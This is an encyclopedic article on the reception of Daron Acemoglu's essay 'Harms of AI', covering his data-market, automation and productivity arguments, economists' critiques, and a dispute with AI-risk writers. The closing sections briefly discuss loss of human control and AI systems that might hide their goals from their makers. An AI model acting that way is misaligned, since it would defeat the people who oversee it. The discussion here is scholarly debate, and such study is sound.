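# The Reception of Acemoglu's "Harms of AI" and Its Place in Debates about AI and Power

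## What the essay argues and how it was published

*Harms of AI* is an essay by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. It describes how artificial intelligence could harm consumers, workers and citizens if governments leave it unregulated. It first circulated as a working paper in 2021, and the final version appeared in 2023 as a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. The essay is mostly about the AI of that period, meaning programs that learn from large data sets to do narrow tasks such as ranking a news feed, recognising a face or predicting what a customer will buy.

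In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2021) argues that the harms come from how companies and governments currently develop and use AI, which is "to empower corporations and governments against workers and citizens", rather than from the nature of the technology. AI could develop in many ways, so its effects depend on the direction of technology, meaning which of its possible uses researchers and firms build. Acemoglu says that a small group of executives and engineers currently chooses this direction, and that an unregulated market gives them little reason to choose well. He therefore argues that governments need to regulate AI and redirect research, and that promoting competition among technology companies may not be enough.

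He has held this position since. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* he complains that "we currently have the wrong direction for AI", with too much automation and too little effort to give workers information and expertise. In an August 2026 interview with Fortune (2026), he called redirecting AI towards human-friendly uses "my bugbear for almost two decades".

### Three groups of harm

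The essay begins with control of information. A platform can gather more data than its users would give up in a fair bargain. A firm that knows its customers well can charge each one close to the most they would pay. A company that has watched millions of similar shoppers may also predict a shopper's impulse purchases better than the shopper can. Acemoglu (2023), in the Handbook version of *Harms of AI*, mentions the chain store Target, which forecast which customers were pregnant and sent them hidden advertisements for baby products. In economic terms, such manipulation is worse than overcharging. Overcharging moves money from buyer to seller, but manipulation also leaves people with products that suit them badly, which reduces total value.

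The essay's argument about work relies on a model that Acemoglu built with the economist Pascual Restrepo. In the model, production consists of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Automation reduces demand for labour by moving tasks from people to machines, but it also lowers costs, which lets firms expand and hire. If the saving is small, the displacement outweighs the hiring, and wages or employment fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that save a firm just enough to be worth adopting but barely raise productivity. Technology can also offset automation by creating new tasks that people do better than machines. Acemoglu argues that wages grew strongly after the Second World War because new tasks arrived alongside rapid automation, and that from the 1980s they no longer arrived fast enough.

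Excessive automation is automation beyond the level that would be best for society, and it can still be profitable for a firm. Suppose a minimum wage holds pay at $20 an hour and a machine does the same work for $19. The firm buys the machine and saves a dollar. If the worker then finds no other job, society has spent $19 of resources on replacing someone who now produces nothing, and output has not grown. The model values an unemployed worker's time at zero, a strong assumption that simplifies the argument. Acemoglu thinks that several other factors also encourage excessive automation. The US tax code taxes labour more heavily than equipment and software, and many AI researchers measure success by "human parity" in a narrow task. In education, he writes, investment has gone into automated grading when AI could instead help teachers adapt lessons to each student. He also argues that employers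 will monitor workers too much, because monitoring can shift money from wages to profits without producing anything. People who hand routine tasks to machines may also lose skills they need for harder ones, much as pupils who never learned arithmetic would struggle with algebra.

Acemoglu's discussion of political harms begins with social media. A right-wing reader is more willing to share a doubtful story if it is right-wing, and even more willing if her audience is right-wing too, because they are unlikely to challenge it. A platform that wants as much sharing as possible does best to mix left- and right-wing users when most news is reliable, but to separate them when much of it is unreliable, so its incentive to build echo chambers is strongest where they do the most damage. Acemoglu also argues that strangers online lack the trust that political conversation needs, so gossip takes its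 place. Surveillance tools let governments stop protests early, and a government that does not fear protest has less reason to compromise. Automation may also weaken workers politically by making their cooperation unnecessary. Near the end, Acemoglu devotes one sceptical paragraph to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

### A data market with two users

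Acemoglu supports many of these claims with small formal models. He uses one, for example, to challenge a standard economic defence of data markets, on the grounds that data about one person are also data about people like her. According to that defence, people who control their own data will sell only for adequate compensation, so companies will use data only where the benefit exceeds the loss of privacy. Surveys also show that people will pay very little to protect their privacy, which suggests that the loss is small.

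In a simple example, one platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to two users. Learning everything about a user is worth 1 to the platform. User 1 values her privacy at less than 1 and user 2 at more than 1, so selling user 2's data does more harm than good. The two users are alike, and their data are correlated. When the platform buys user 1's data, it also learns a good deal about user 2, who has agreed to nothing. User 2 then has little privacy left to protect and will accept a low price for the rest. Once the platform can get user 2's data, it no longer needs user 1's, so the price of user 1's data collapses too.

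Some invented figures show how far this can go. Let the correlation be 0.99, and suppose that each user's data reveal her own characteristics exactly. Either user's data then give away 98 percent (0.99 squared) of what there is to know about the other, and each has only the last 2 percent to sell. Formally, a user who values her privacy at v, and who expects the other to sell, will accept

v × (1 − ρ²)

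where ρ is the correlation. If user 1's v is 0.5 and user 2's is 10, they will accept about 0.01 and 0.20. The platform pays 0.21 for information worth 2 to it, and the users lose privacy that they value at 10.5. It even makes sense for the platform to buy from user 2 at a small loss, since user 1 on her own could have held out for 0.5. As ρ approaches 1, both prices fall to zero, however much either user values her privacy.

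This can happen even if neither user is careless. Suppose both value their privacy at more than 1, so both sales are wasteful. With the same correlation, the platform can still buy from both at a profit unless their valuations exceed about 50, because each accepts a low price when she expects the other to sell. The model's main contribution is therefore the result that a low price for data is poor evidence that people do not care about privacy.

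The result depends on a very high correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, each user could still charge three quarters of what her privacy is worth to her, and the platform in the first example would not buy from user 2, though it would still learn something about her from user 1. Finding where real data markets lie between those cases requires measurement. Acemoglu writes that nobody knows for sure whether the effect is important in practice, and he grants that if data are as valuable as the industry presumes, the benefits will outweigh this harm.

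### Why more competition may not help

Acemoglu's slides for an October 2021 talk, *Harms of AI* (2021), list competition, economists' usual remedy for a powerful platform, as one of two "non-starters". The other is the hope that innovation will solve the problem by itself. His reasons for rejecting competition differ by market. In work on data markets, Acemoglu and three co-authors found that two platforms competing for users can make the data problem worse. Where consumers do not realise how well companies can predict their weaknesses, a second company will exploit them too. Rival social networks that all depend on engagement may all create echo chambers.

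Acemoglu's model of pricing is the most interesting case because competition first fails and then, under certain conditions, works. Two firms sell rival versions of a product to customers with different tastes. In a numerical example, a perfect match is worth 100 to a customer, and the worst mismatch reduces that value by 12. Before AI, both firms charge 12, and customers keep an average surplus of 87. Then one firm learns the exact tastes of its past customers, tailors the product to each of them and charges 100. The other firm no longer faces price competition, so it raises its price to 99.25. The customers' average surplus falls to 0.25, even though the total value created rises slightly.

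Giving the second firm the same tools for its own past customers does not lower prices, because each firm then becomes a monopolist over the customers it has data on. Prices fall only if each firm can also get data about the other's customers and the two do not collude. The model therefore supports the abstract's wording, that competition alone "may be insufficient", better than it supports the slides' blunter "non-starter".

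Innovation fails because corporations have more money to spend on tools for exploiting data than consumers have for tools to protect it, and researchers follow the demand. In a column for VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, Acemoglu adds that a larger number of big technology companies might well share the same business model, so he does not consider antitrust law sufficient.

### Precaution and the state of the evidence

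Acemoglu proposes regulation as the remedy. Rules could remove the parts of a person's data that reveal information about others, or restrict how platforms use what they learn. Policy could discourage automation that saves little and encourage new tasks, although he concedes that regulators would struggle to distinguish AI that creates tasks from AI that automates low-skilled work and empowers managers. He also proposes a "precautionary regulatory principle", under which regulators would slow down, in advance, uses of AI whose damage would be politically and socially hard to undo after wide adoption. He reasons that if AI weakens democratic scrutiny, the companies that profit from it become harder to regulate later. The Handbook chapter applies the principle chiefly to AI that affects political debate and democratic politics, and the VoxEU column extends it to automation and the monitoring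 of workers.

Acemoglu's argument relies heavily on this principle because the evidence was thin, as he said repeatedly. He calls the arguments theoretical at the start and end of the chapter, and acknowledges in the abstract that there is "no conclusive evidence" that the costs are imminent or substantial. His strongest empirical result, an estimate with Restrepo that automation explains 50 to 70 percent of the variation in US wage changes across groups of workers, covers 1980 to 2016, and AI activity in American workplaces picked up only after that. Workplaces that adopted AI did hire less, which he describes as consistent with his fears but not proof of them.

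Without firm evidence, the case for acting early depends on how irreversible the harms are, and this varies. A government could cap prices or restrict price discrimination years later, but restoring a free press or a protest movement would be harder. Acemoglu is less guarded in the VoxEU column than in the essay, writing that current AI is more likely to bring social harm than the gains its promoters promise.

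### From working paper to Handbook chapter

Acemoglu made an earlier version of the argument in "AI's Future Doesn't Have to Be Dystopian", published in the magazine *Boston Review* on 20 May 2021. The manuscript of Acemoglu's *Harms of AI* (2021), written for the Oxford Handbook, is dated August. In September the National Bureau of Economic Research, the main American outlet for economists' working papers, released it as working paper 29247, and the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a European network of economists, issued it as discussion paper 16524. Acemoglu gave a talk in October for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. A VoxEU column gave general readers a short version of the paper without the models. The paper also led Brookings, a Washington think tank, to hold *The promises and risks of artificial intelligence* (2021), an hour's conversation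 with Acemoglu, on 13 December.

Oxford University Press published the chapter online on 18 July 2023. ChatGPT had been out for more than seven months by then, but the chapter's examples still come from news feeds, targeted advertising and warehouse monitoring. The abstract is almost word for word the same as in the 2021 working paper. The models, which were in the working paper's main text, are now in an appendix, and the chapter's main text describes them in plain language.

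The conclusion changed more. Acemoglu called a redirection of AI research "unlikely" in 2021 but "challenging" in 2023, when he also added that redirecting technology does not mean withholding technological advances. This addition answers the suspicion that "redirecting" AI research means stopping it. He gives no new reason for the greater hope, and he still warns that AI is harder to regulate than most technologies. He also replaced a citation to "Men of Genius", a book manuscript he wrote with the economist Simon Johnson, with one to *Power and Progress*, their book on technology and prosperity.

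Acemoglu's *Harms of AI* (2021) has fewer citations than one might expect given his fame. On 10 April 2026, EconPapers, an online index of economics research, showed nine for the working-paper version. This is an undercount because it covers only works in RePEc, the database behind the index. IDEAS, which also draws on RePEc, lists eight works that cite the essay, and about half of them deal with its main subjects. Delbono, Reggiani and Sandrini, for instance, study the sale of data to competing firms, and Berg, Green and colleagues study digital technology and job quality in Europe. The others range from work on drug safety to a paper by Noy and Uher that treats AI, solar flares, super-volcanoes and pandemics as possible catastrophes. Summerfield and colleagues also cite the essay in their 2024 work on AI and democracy.

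## "Power and Progress" and the dispute among economists

Most of the public argument about Acemoglu's view of automation has concerned *Power and Progress* (2023) rather than the essay. In the book, he and Simon Johnson, an MIT colleague who shared the Nobel prize with him, trace a thousand years of conflict over who gains from new technology. Their cases include medieval farming, cotton mills, the Panama Canal and, finally, AI.

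### What the book added to the essay

Acemoglu and Johnson attack the belief that rising productivity lifts wages more or less automatically, which they call the "productivity bandwagon" in a later paper on the same history (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). In their view, workers gain only if technology creates new tasks for them and they have enough bargaining power to claim a share. Their main evidence is early industrial Britain. *Live Long and Prosper*, Loungani's (2023) review for the International Monetary Fund, reports their finding that machines did not raise workers' incomes there for almost a hundred years. Handloom weavers did especially badly. According to the socialist magazine Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026), Acemoglu and Johnson's figures show the weavers' real wages falling by at least 25 percent, with no new industries for them to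 move into.

"Harms of AI" says that a small group of executives and engineers chooses the direction of technology, and *Power and Progress* tries to explain how such groups get to choose. Acemoglu and Johnson define power as the ability to achieve one's objectives, whether through persuasion, law or violence. Slaveowners took the profits of the cotton gin by force, while modern technology founders, on this account, persuaded the public to weaken the institutions that protected workers. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in *Book review*, objects that a definition this broad covers whatever caused an outcome and so explains nothing. He has a point about remedies, because Acemoglu and Johnson concede that luck plays a large part in which ideas catch on, and a government cannot do much about luck.

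Acemoglu and Johnson call for stronger unions and labour laws, and they want the state to push companies towards technology that helps workers. A hostile review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also titled *Power and Progress*, quotes them as treating antitrust as "a complementary tool" to that aim, which fits the doubts about competition in "Harms of AI". The reviewer calls their programme a "new statist agenda" built on an uncritical use of economic history. The economist Fiona Scott Morton (2024), in *Can Massive Technological Progress Hurt Workers?*, also describes the book's thesis as radical. From the left, Dean Baker of CEPR, a Washington think tank, objects that they do not take their critique of power far enough, since the people at the top rely on politics for their gains too.

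### Electrification, the favourable case

Electrification is one of the book's main examples of a technology that was good for workers. Electric power did not raise productivity much until manufacturers reorganised their factories around it, which took decades. To do so they relied on engineers and other white-collar staff, who collected information about production, looked for savings and redesigned the process. These employees also helped install specialised electrical machines, which created new manual work such as welding, punching and machine operation, much of it fairly well paid. As output grew, factories needed more managers and clerks. Wholesalers and shops then hired people to sell the goods, so demand for labour spread well beyond manufacturing.

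These steps alone did not bring shared prosperity. Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, notes that the first four decades of the twentieth century were hardly good for workers, and that the gains spread widely only after the Second World War, when unions were strong. The delay supports the claim that bargaining power matters, but it also makes electricity's contribution harder to isolate, because so much else had changed by then.

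Smith asks how anyone knows that electricity created more work than it removed. Electric lights replaced candle-making, washing machines replaced housework, and the telegraph gave jobs to operators but took them from messengers. Acemoglu can offer a partial answer. In *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), an episode of the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast Conversations with Tyler, he cites research by David Autor and co-authors which suggests that about 40 to 50 percent of the work Americans do today is related to new tasks. This supports the general importance of new tasks but does not show which inventions produced them.

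Smith's strongest counterexample is that China and Bangladesh industrialised with textile machines descended from the British ones, yet wages in China soared and incomes in Bangladesh tripled after 1990. If similar looms accompanied stagnation in Britain and fast growth in China and Bangladesh, the looms cannot explain the difference. This fits Acemoglu and Johnson's claim that a technology's effects depend on the society using it, but it is harder to reconcile with their proposal to steer what inventors build.

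Smith's argument about Japan is less convincing. Acemoglu and Johnson praise Japanese carmakers for creating new tasks alongside robots, and Smith replies that Japanese manufacturing wages have fallen since the early 1990s. But he also says that wages fell throughout the country, so the decline in manufacturing is weak evidence about how car factories used robots.

### Gans on so-so automation

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, agrees that the direction of technology is a choice, and he admires the book's treatment of power. But he thinks its view of AI depends on two doubtful assumptions: that AI will not raise productivity much at present, and that employers who adopt it usually take a short-term view of what their workers contribute.

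Acemoglu and Johnson argue that simply replacing people with machines will seldom raise productivity much, because people are already good at most of what they do, having built up the relevant skills over centuries. Their examples of so-so automation are self-checkout kiosks that work badly and algorithms that perform worse than the customer-service staff they replace. Gans answers that AI tools had already raised programmers' productivity by as much as 50 percent and could cut error rates in many medical uses. He also argues that firms will adopt AI only where the gain is large, because redesigning the jobs and systems around it is hard.

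This argument is good for hospitals or engineering firms but weaker for the kiosk, which a shop can install without changing much else. It is also about the firm's gain, which, as the essay argues, can be larger than society's.

Both sides cite radiology when discussing the charge that employers are short-sighted. AI experts once advised against training more radiologists, yet demand for them has increased since 2016. Acemoglu and Johnson explain this by saying that diagnosis requires judgement that machines lack. They add that screening for diabetic eye disease improves most in accuracy when an algorithm identifies the difficult cases and passes them to specialists. Gans argues that the same facts show employers do not discard expertise. He is right that this is evidence against the charge, but radiologists are harder to replace than call-centre staff, and Gans himself expected employment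 in remote customer service to start falling fairly quickly.

Gans developed a further objection with two Toronto colleagues in *Do we want less automation?*, a short article in *Science* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023). They argue that automating one task can augment labour elsewhere. A navigation app, for example, automates route-finding, so people who have never memorised a city can drive a taxi in it. They suggest that AI could similarly reduce inequality by letting lower-wage workers perform at a level that used to take years to reach.

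Experienced drivers lose from such an app because their knowledge is no longer scarce. Acemoglu (2024) adds a second difficulty in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. In his model, making low-skilled workers more productive at certain tasks can increase inequality if they get no new tasks. This could happen, for example, if the price of their work falls as they produce more of it, so that customers and employers keep most of the gain. Acemoglu also concedes, as he did not in the 2021 essay, that AI is unlikely to increase inequality as much as earlier automation did, because it affects demographic groups more evenly. He still expects AI to widen the gap between income from capital and income from labour.

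### Would regulation send the work abroad?

In *Income Inequality, Cause and Cure*, Kausik (2022) objects to "Harms of AI" itself, quoting its abstract and replying that regulating automation centrally "will simply cause those job tasks to move offshore". Kausik, a former technology entrepreneur, would let automation proceed and spread its profits. Under his plan, employers would pay an extra amount equal to about 8.7 percent of wages into a stock-market fund, which would pay out to workers over time.

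He offers no evidence for the claim about offshoring. It cannot hold for work that must be done on site, such as nursing or stacking shelves, though it is more plausible for call centres and software. Acemoglu and Johnson answer the general worry about competitiveness by arguing that countries where labour has more power make different choices about automation and still have globally competitive firms. Gans finds this reply compelling. Another weakness of the share plan is that contributions are a percentage of wages, so a worker who loses a job to a machine stops receiving them.

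### The 0.66 percent forecast

The dispute became numerical in 2024, when Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add over ten years to total factor productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, which lets economists add up small improvements across an economy. The overall gain is the share of output that comes from affected tasks times the average cost saving in those tasks.

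The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page from a research centre that Acemoglu co-directs, sets out the inputs. Tasks that AI could affect account for 20 percent of GDP, and automating 23 percent of them would be profitable, which leaves 4.6 percent of GDP. AI saves 27 percent of labour costs on average, and labour makes up 53.5 percent of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4 percent. The calculation is then

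0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66 percent over the whole decade, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high. The early studies covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, and after allowing for harder tasks he lowered the figure to less than 0.53 percent.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula that year and got a result ten times as large.

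| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Economists disagree most about how much of the economy AI can affect. In 2026 Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three co-authors used a formula similar to Acemoglu's for three scenarios running to 2030. The projected gains over six years were 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent, so even the smallest reaches Acemoglu's ten-year total.

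A more basic objection is that the formula counts only savings on tasks that people do now. It omits new tasks, improvements to work that machines already do, and faster scientific research. Acemoglu acknowledged that new tasks could matter more than cost savings, but he estimated only the effect of harmful ones, such as designing manipulative advertising. He left out science because he did not expect large advances from AI within ten years.

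Acemoglu's omission of new tasks is odd, given how much weight he puts on them elsewhere. Someone applying the same formula to electricity in 1900 would have counted cheaper light and power but missed the reorganised factories and new jobs such as welding. The 0.66 percent figure is therefore an upper limit on the gains from one source, calculated from studies of early models. It fits his wider argument best as an estimate of what AI will deliver if firms use it mainly to replace people.

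### The evidence by late 2026

The forecast runs to 2034, so nobody can check it yet, and a gain of 0.07 points a year would be too small to detect in national statistics. Cowen pressed Acemoglu on the forecast in July 2026, citing the late 1990s, when computers raised annual productivity growth by at least half a percentage point. Half a point a year for a decade would come to about 5 percent, nearly eight times the forecast's ceiling. Acemoglu replied that he expected one or two very fast years within a slow decade, as happened with computers. A short boom would therefore not refute him, and the average over the decade is the fairer test.

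Some of his inputs have held up better than others. He told Conversations with Tyler that models had advanced faster than he expected, but that practical applications had developed "pretty sluggishly". He would revise his estimate upwards "a little bit, but not radically". AI agents, which carry out long series of steps on their own, could change this if they give small firms ready-made applications within two or three years. His reason for leaving out science now looks weaker. By August he was telling the Fortune journalist Lichtenberg that frontier models were making genuine scientific and mathematical advances, and that "the way proofs are being done" was great. A proof adds little to GDP directly, but his model leaves out any research that later raises GDP.

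Many companies use AI, but often only in limited ways. In April 2026 the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* cited US Census Bureau data in which nearly one company in five had used AI in the previous two weeks. It also described a Stanford study, co-written by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, that found falling employment among entry-level workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. Acemoglu points out that employment in customer service and manufacturing has barely changed, so the fast decline Gans predicted in call centres had not happened by August. Both findings can be true, since a firm that stops hiring beginners may keep its existing staff for years. Economists still disagree about the overall effect on jobs. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 economists, which beSpacific (2026) mentions in *We Must Act Now*, eight expected no net change in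 jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains.

Acemoglu's theory makes its clearest prediction about labour's share of income, which automation should lower even where wages rise. He says that his own papers and another 20 or 30 confirm this for firms and industries. Cowen answers that labour's share in the United States has fallen only from 62 to 60 percent once pay in company shares is included, and he cites a French study that finds no harm from automation up to 2019. As Acemoglu says, national figures reflect many changes besides automation, but for the same reason they cannot show that automation has done the damage he fears.

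In August 2026 Smith questioned whether Acemoglu's work on automation was consistent. A new paper by Acemoglu, Autor and two co-authors finds that wages grew faster in places with lower birth rates, and attributes this to labour-saving technology that firms adopted when young workers were scarce. Smith contrasted this with the abstract of "Harms of AI", which warns of automation that pushes wages down without raising productivity. He also doubted the finding itself, because the cross-country result is no longer statistically significant after controlling for education, urbanisation and other factors.

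Acemoglu had already told Cowen that both views come from the same model. When no workers are available for a job, a machine that does it displaces no one, so it adds to output. This makes the two papers compatible, but it also narrows the essay's warning, because much more automation will be helpful if workforces shrink across the rich world.

### Acemoglu's position in 2026 and the economists' statement

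Acemoglu still expects slow change. In June 2026 he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, that AI would add about 0.55 percent to total factor productivity over a decade. He said very large gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities). In an essay published in July and translated by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu, 2026), he predicts that AI will be able to fully take over less than 5 percent of work within ten years.

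In the July essay he proposes equal tax rates for labour and capital, subsidies for demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising, and a market in which experts can sell high-quality data. He now calls the goal "pro-worker AI", meaning AI that gives people the information and expertise to do new or more sophisticated work. When Cowen asked what regulating for this would involve, Acemoglu said he had never wanted a regulator to decide which AI is pro-worker, and that policy should be secondary to a change in what technology companies aim for. His answer weakens Kausik's objection to central regulation, but makes it less clear why companies would change their aims. The Economist attacked him that August as both pessimistic and unspecific, and even Jacobin, which defended him, called his proposals too vague.

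On 13 July 2026 a group of economists released a short appeal titled "We Must Act Now". Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Ajay Agrawal and the researcher Tom Cunningham organised it, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), and more than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported nearly 2,000 signatories. Acemoglu signed, and the MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) confirms that its co-directors, including Johnson, also signed. Other signatories included Paul Krugman and Cowen, and The Decoder also lists senior staff from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

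The signatories say that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They mention large-scale job losses as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society", which is close to what Acemoglu has long argued. Agrawal, who in 2023 had questioned the case for less automation, helped organise the statement. But it proposes no specific policy, and Axios attributes its broad support to its vagueness. The transformation it describes is far larger than Acemoglu's own forecast, but he could sign without contradicting himself because the statement says only that this "could" happen.

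John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing. He wrote that he was glad nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. For Acemoglu and Johnson, however, the unsteered machines of early industrial Britain are the main example of progress that took most of a century to benefit workers.

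## The dispute over present harms and superintelligence

Unlike the economists who criticized Acemoglu, writers on AI risk thought he was too quick to dismiss catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes death or loss of human control on a very large scale. The blogger Scott Alexander made this complaint at length, but he was answering a newspaper article Acemoglu published in July 2021, shortly before the August manuscript of "Harms of AI".

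### The newspaper article and the essay

Acemoglu (2021), in *The AI we should fear is already here*, told readers of the Washington Post to be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". He noted that the physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others had warned about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But he wrote that almost all progress had come in narrow tasks and that AI had nothing close to true reasoning. He argued that narrow AI was already doing harm by displacing workers, helping China to watch the Uyghurs and influencing bail decisions in American courts. He ended by telling readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

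"Harms of AI" is much milder than the newspaper article, which implies that superintelligence should be ignored. The essay lists the alignment problem among "other potential costs", after discrimination and AI-powered weapons. Acemoglu calls the fear of machines turning against humans "somewhat overblown" and says that such concerns "often distract from shorter-term problems". But he adds that they deserve "careful consideration, monitoring, and preparation", which would mean funding research on superintelligence. He says he left the subject out of his main argument because space was short and it is further from his expertise.

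In the introduction to the 2021 version of the essay, Acemoglu mentions "evil" superintelligence among the topics he leaves out. He changed "evil" to "misaligned" in the 2023 chapter. The new word is fairer to the people he disagrees with, because they usually worry that a machine could do great damage without malice while pursuing a badly specified goal.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, first objects to the logic of the newspaper article. He takes Acemoglu to be arguing that AI cannot be dangerous later because it is dangerous now, and compares this to saying that nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100 because climate change already causes wildfires. Alexander is right that present danger is no argument against future danger, but he goes too far in saying that the article contains no other argument. He quotes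 but never answers Acemoglu's remark that AI is nowhere near true reasoning, which is a reason, good or bad, to think superintelligence is a long way off.

Alexander's next objection concerns jobs. Acemoglu told Post readers that firms which increase their use of AI by 1 percent reduce hiring by about 1 percent, citing a paper he had written with three colleagues. Alexander found that the paper also reports "no discernible relationship" between exposure to AI and employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. This makes job losses a weaker example of the visible harms that the article told readers to put ahead of speculative ones.

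The objection about jobs does not apply to the essay, because Acemoglu says repeatedly that his arguments there are theoretical. But if the evidence for present harms is thin too, it gives no reason to rank them above future ones. The essay's precautionary principle makes that ranking even harder to justify, because few things would be harder to undo than losing control of a superintelligent system. Acemoglu even suggests that governments should perhaps regulate AI-powered weapons before developers have finished the prototypes. By the same standard, early action on alignment is justified too, unless the risk is tiny, and he offers no argument that it is.

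Alexander also asks how government oversight would restrain the Chinese surveillance state, which is itself a form of government oversight. He adds that the sixteenth-century Catholic Church would have loved to regulate the printing press for the good of public discourse. This objection does apply to the essay, because Acemoglu names governments among those who gain from harmful AI and then asks governments to regulate it. He acknowledges the difficulty in his *Written Testimony* (2023) for a US Senate committee, noting that the press broke the elite's monopoly on information but that Napoleon and other rulers used it to centralise control. He answers that democratic governance matters most, which may work in the United States but offers little to people in China.

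Alexander's most important point is that a superintelligent system would be "an entirely new class of actor", with ethics that its makers only partly control. Most of what Acemoglu fears is people using a powerful tool badly, and Alexander says that electricity also helps dictators and spreads propaganda. Acemoglu's essay does not answer the objection about a new class of actor. Its remedies change what companies and governments want to do with AI, or what the law lets them do, and none of them helps if a system does not do what its owner wants. Acemoglu could fairly say that he was writing about something else, but then "somewhat overblown" is a passing opinion from outside his field and should carry little weight.

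Alexander thinks the dispute is unnecessary, because research into how AI systems reach their decisions could explain a parole algorithm today and later reveal whether a more advanced system is hiding its goals. In *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of the Oxford Handbook, Dafoe also thinks that work on different kinds of risk overlaps considerably. He cites Acemoglu on polarisation and manipulation in his list of "potential extreme risks".

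### How far off, and how likely?

Participants in the dispute conflate three claims: that advanced AI is far off, that it poses little risk, and that attention to it crowds out present harms. Each claim needs its own evidence, since how soon a danger might arrive doesn't determine how likely it is.

Acemoglu was clearest about timing in his Senate testimony of November 2023, when he said he did not believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was feasible "within the next several decades". Three years is too short a time to refute that forecast, but the reasons he gave in 2021 no longer hold. He wrote then that AI was "not even that good" at language comprehension and problem-solving. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, reported that agents could complete some tasks that would take people weeks. Acemoglu now grants that frontier models make mathematical discoveries.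 He told Lichtenberg in August 2026 that "you have to really have your head in the sand" to think AI is a "stochastic parrot", a program that merely produces plausible-sounding text. He added that the models still need "detailed babysitting", and nobody can predict a date for AGI from their successes so far. But his forecast now looks much too confident, and anyone who dismissed catastrophic risk because AI could not reason needs a new argument.

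Acemoglu gives no estimate of the size of the risk and does not say whose estimate he considers "somewhat overblown." Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction from human-level AI at 5 percent. Such forecasts have no track record, so the true figure could be much lower. If it were half a percent, the researchers' worry would be overblown by a factor of ten, but the risk would still justify a good deal of regulation.

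Some people find the idea of uncontrolled AI implausible. Dafoe suggests that they start with the more familiar problem of how a society controls its corporations, armies and political parties. Existing solutions are patchy and sometimes fail badly, as in a military coup. A capable AI system would be one more powerful entity to keep in check. The comparison does not give a probability either, but it ought to appeal to Acemoglu, whose work on institutions is largely about restraining the powerful.

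### Testing the distraction claim

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms became common in 2023, when such talk reached governments. An editorial in *Nature* that year urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang, low bar*, an academic article on assessing extreme risks that criticises the editorial.

Acemoglu has made two versions of the claim. In the essay, he argues that worry about superintelligence distracts from present harms. In his testimony, he complains that the pursuit of general intelligence distracts from building useful tools, such as one that helps an electrician diagnose a rare fault by drawing on similar cases. The second version concerns what engineers build, and it fits better with his wider argument about the direction of technology. Many people who fear superintelligence could agree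 with this version, since they do not want companies racing towards AGI either.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the version about harms. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in writing style from affecting the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

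The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings. The p-values are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses in the studies. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
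| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

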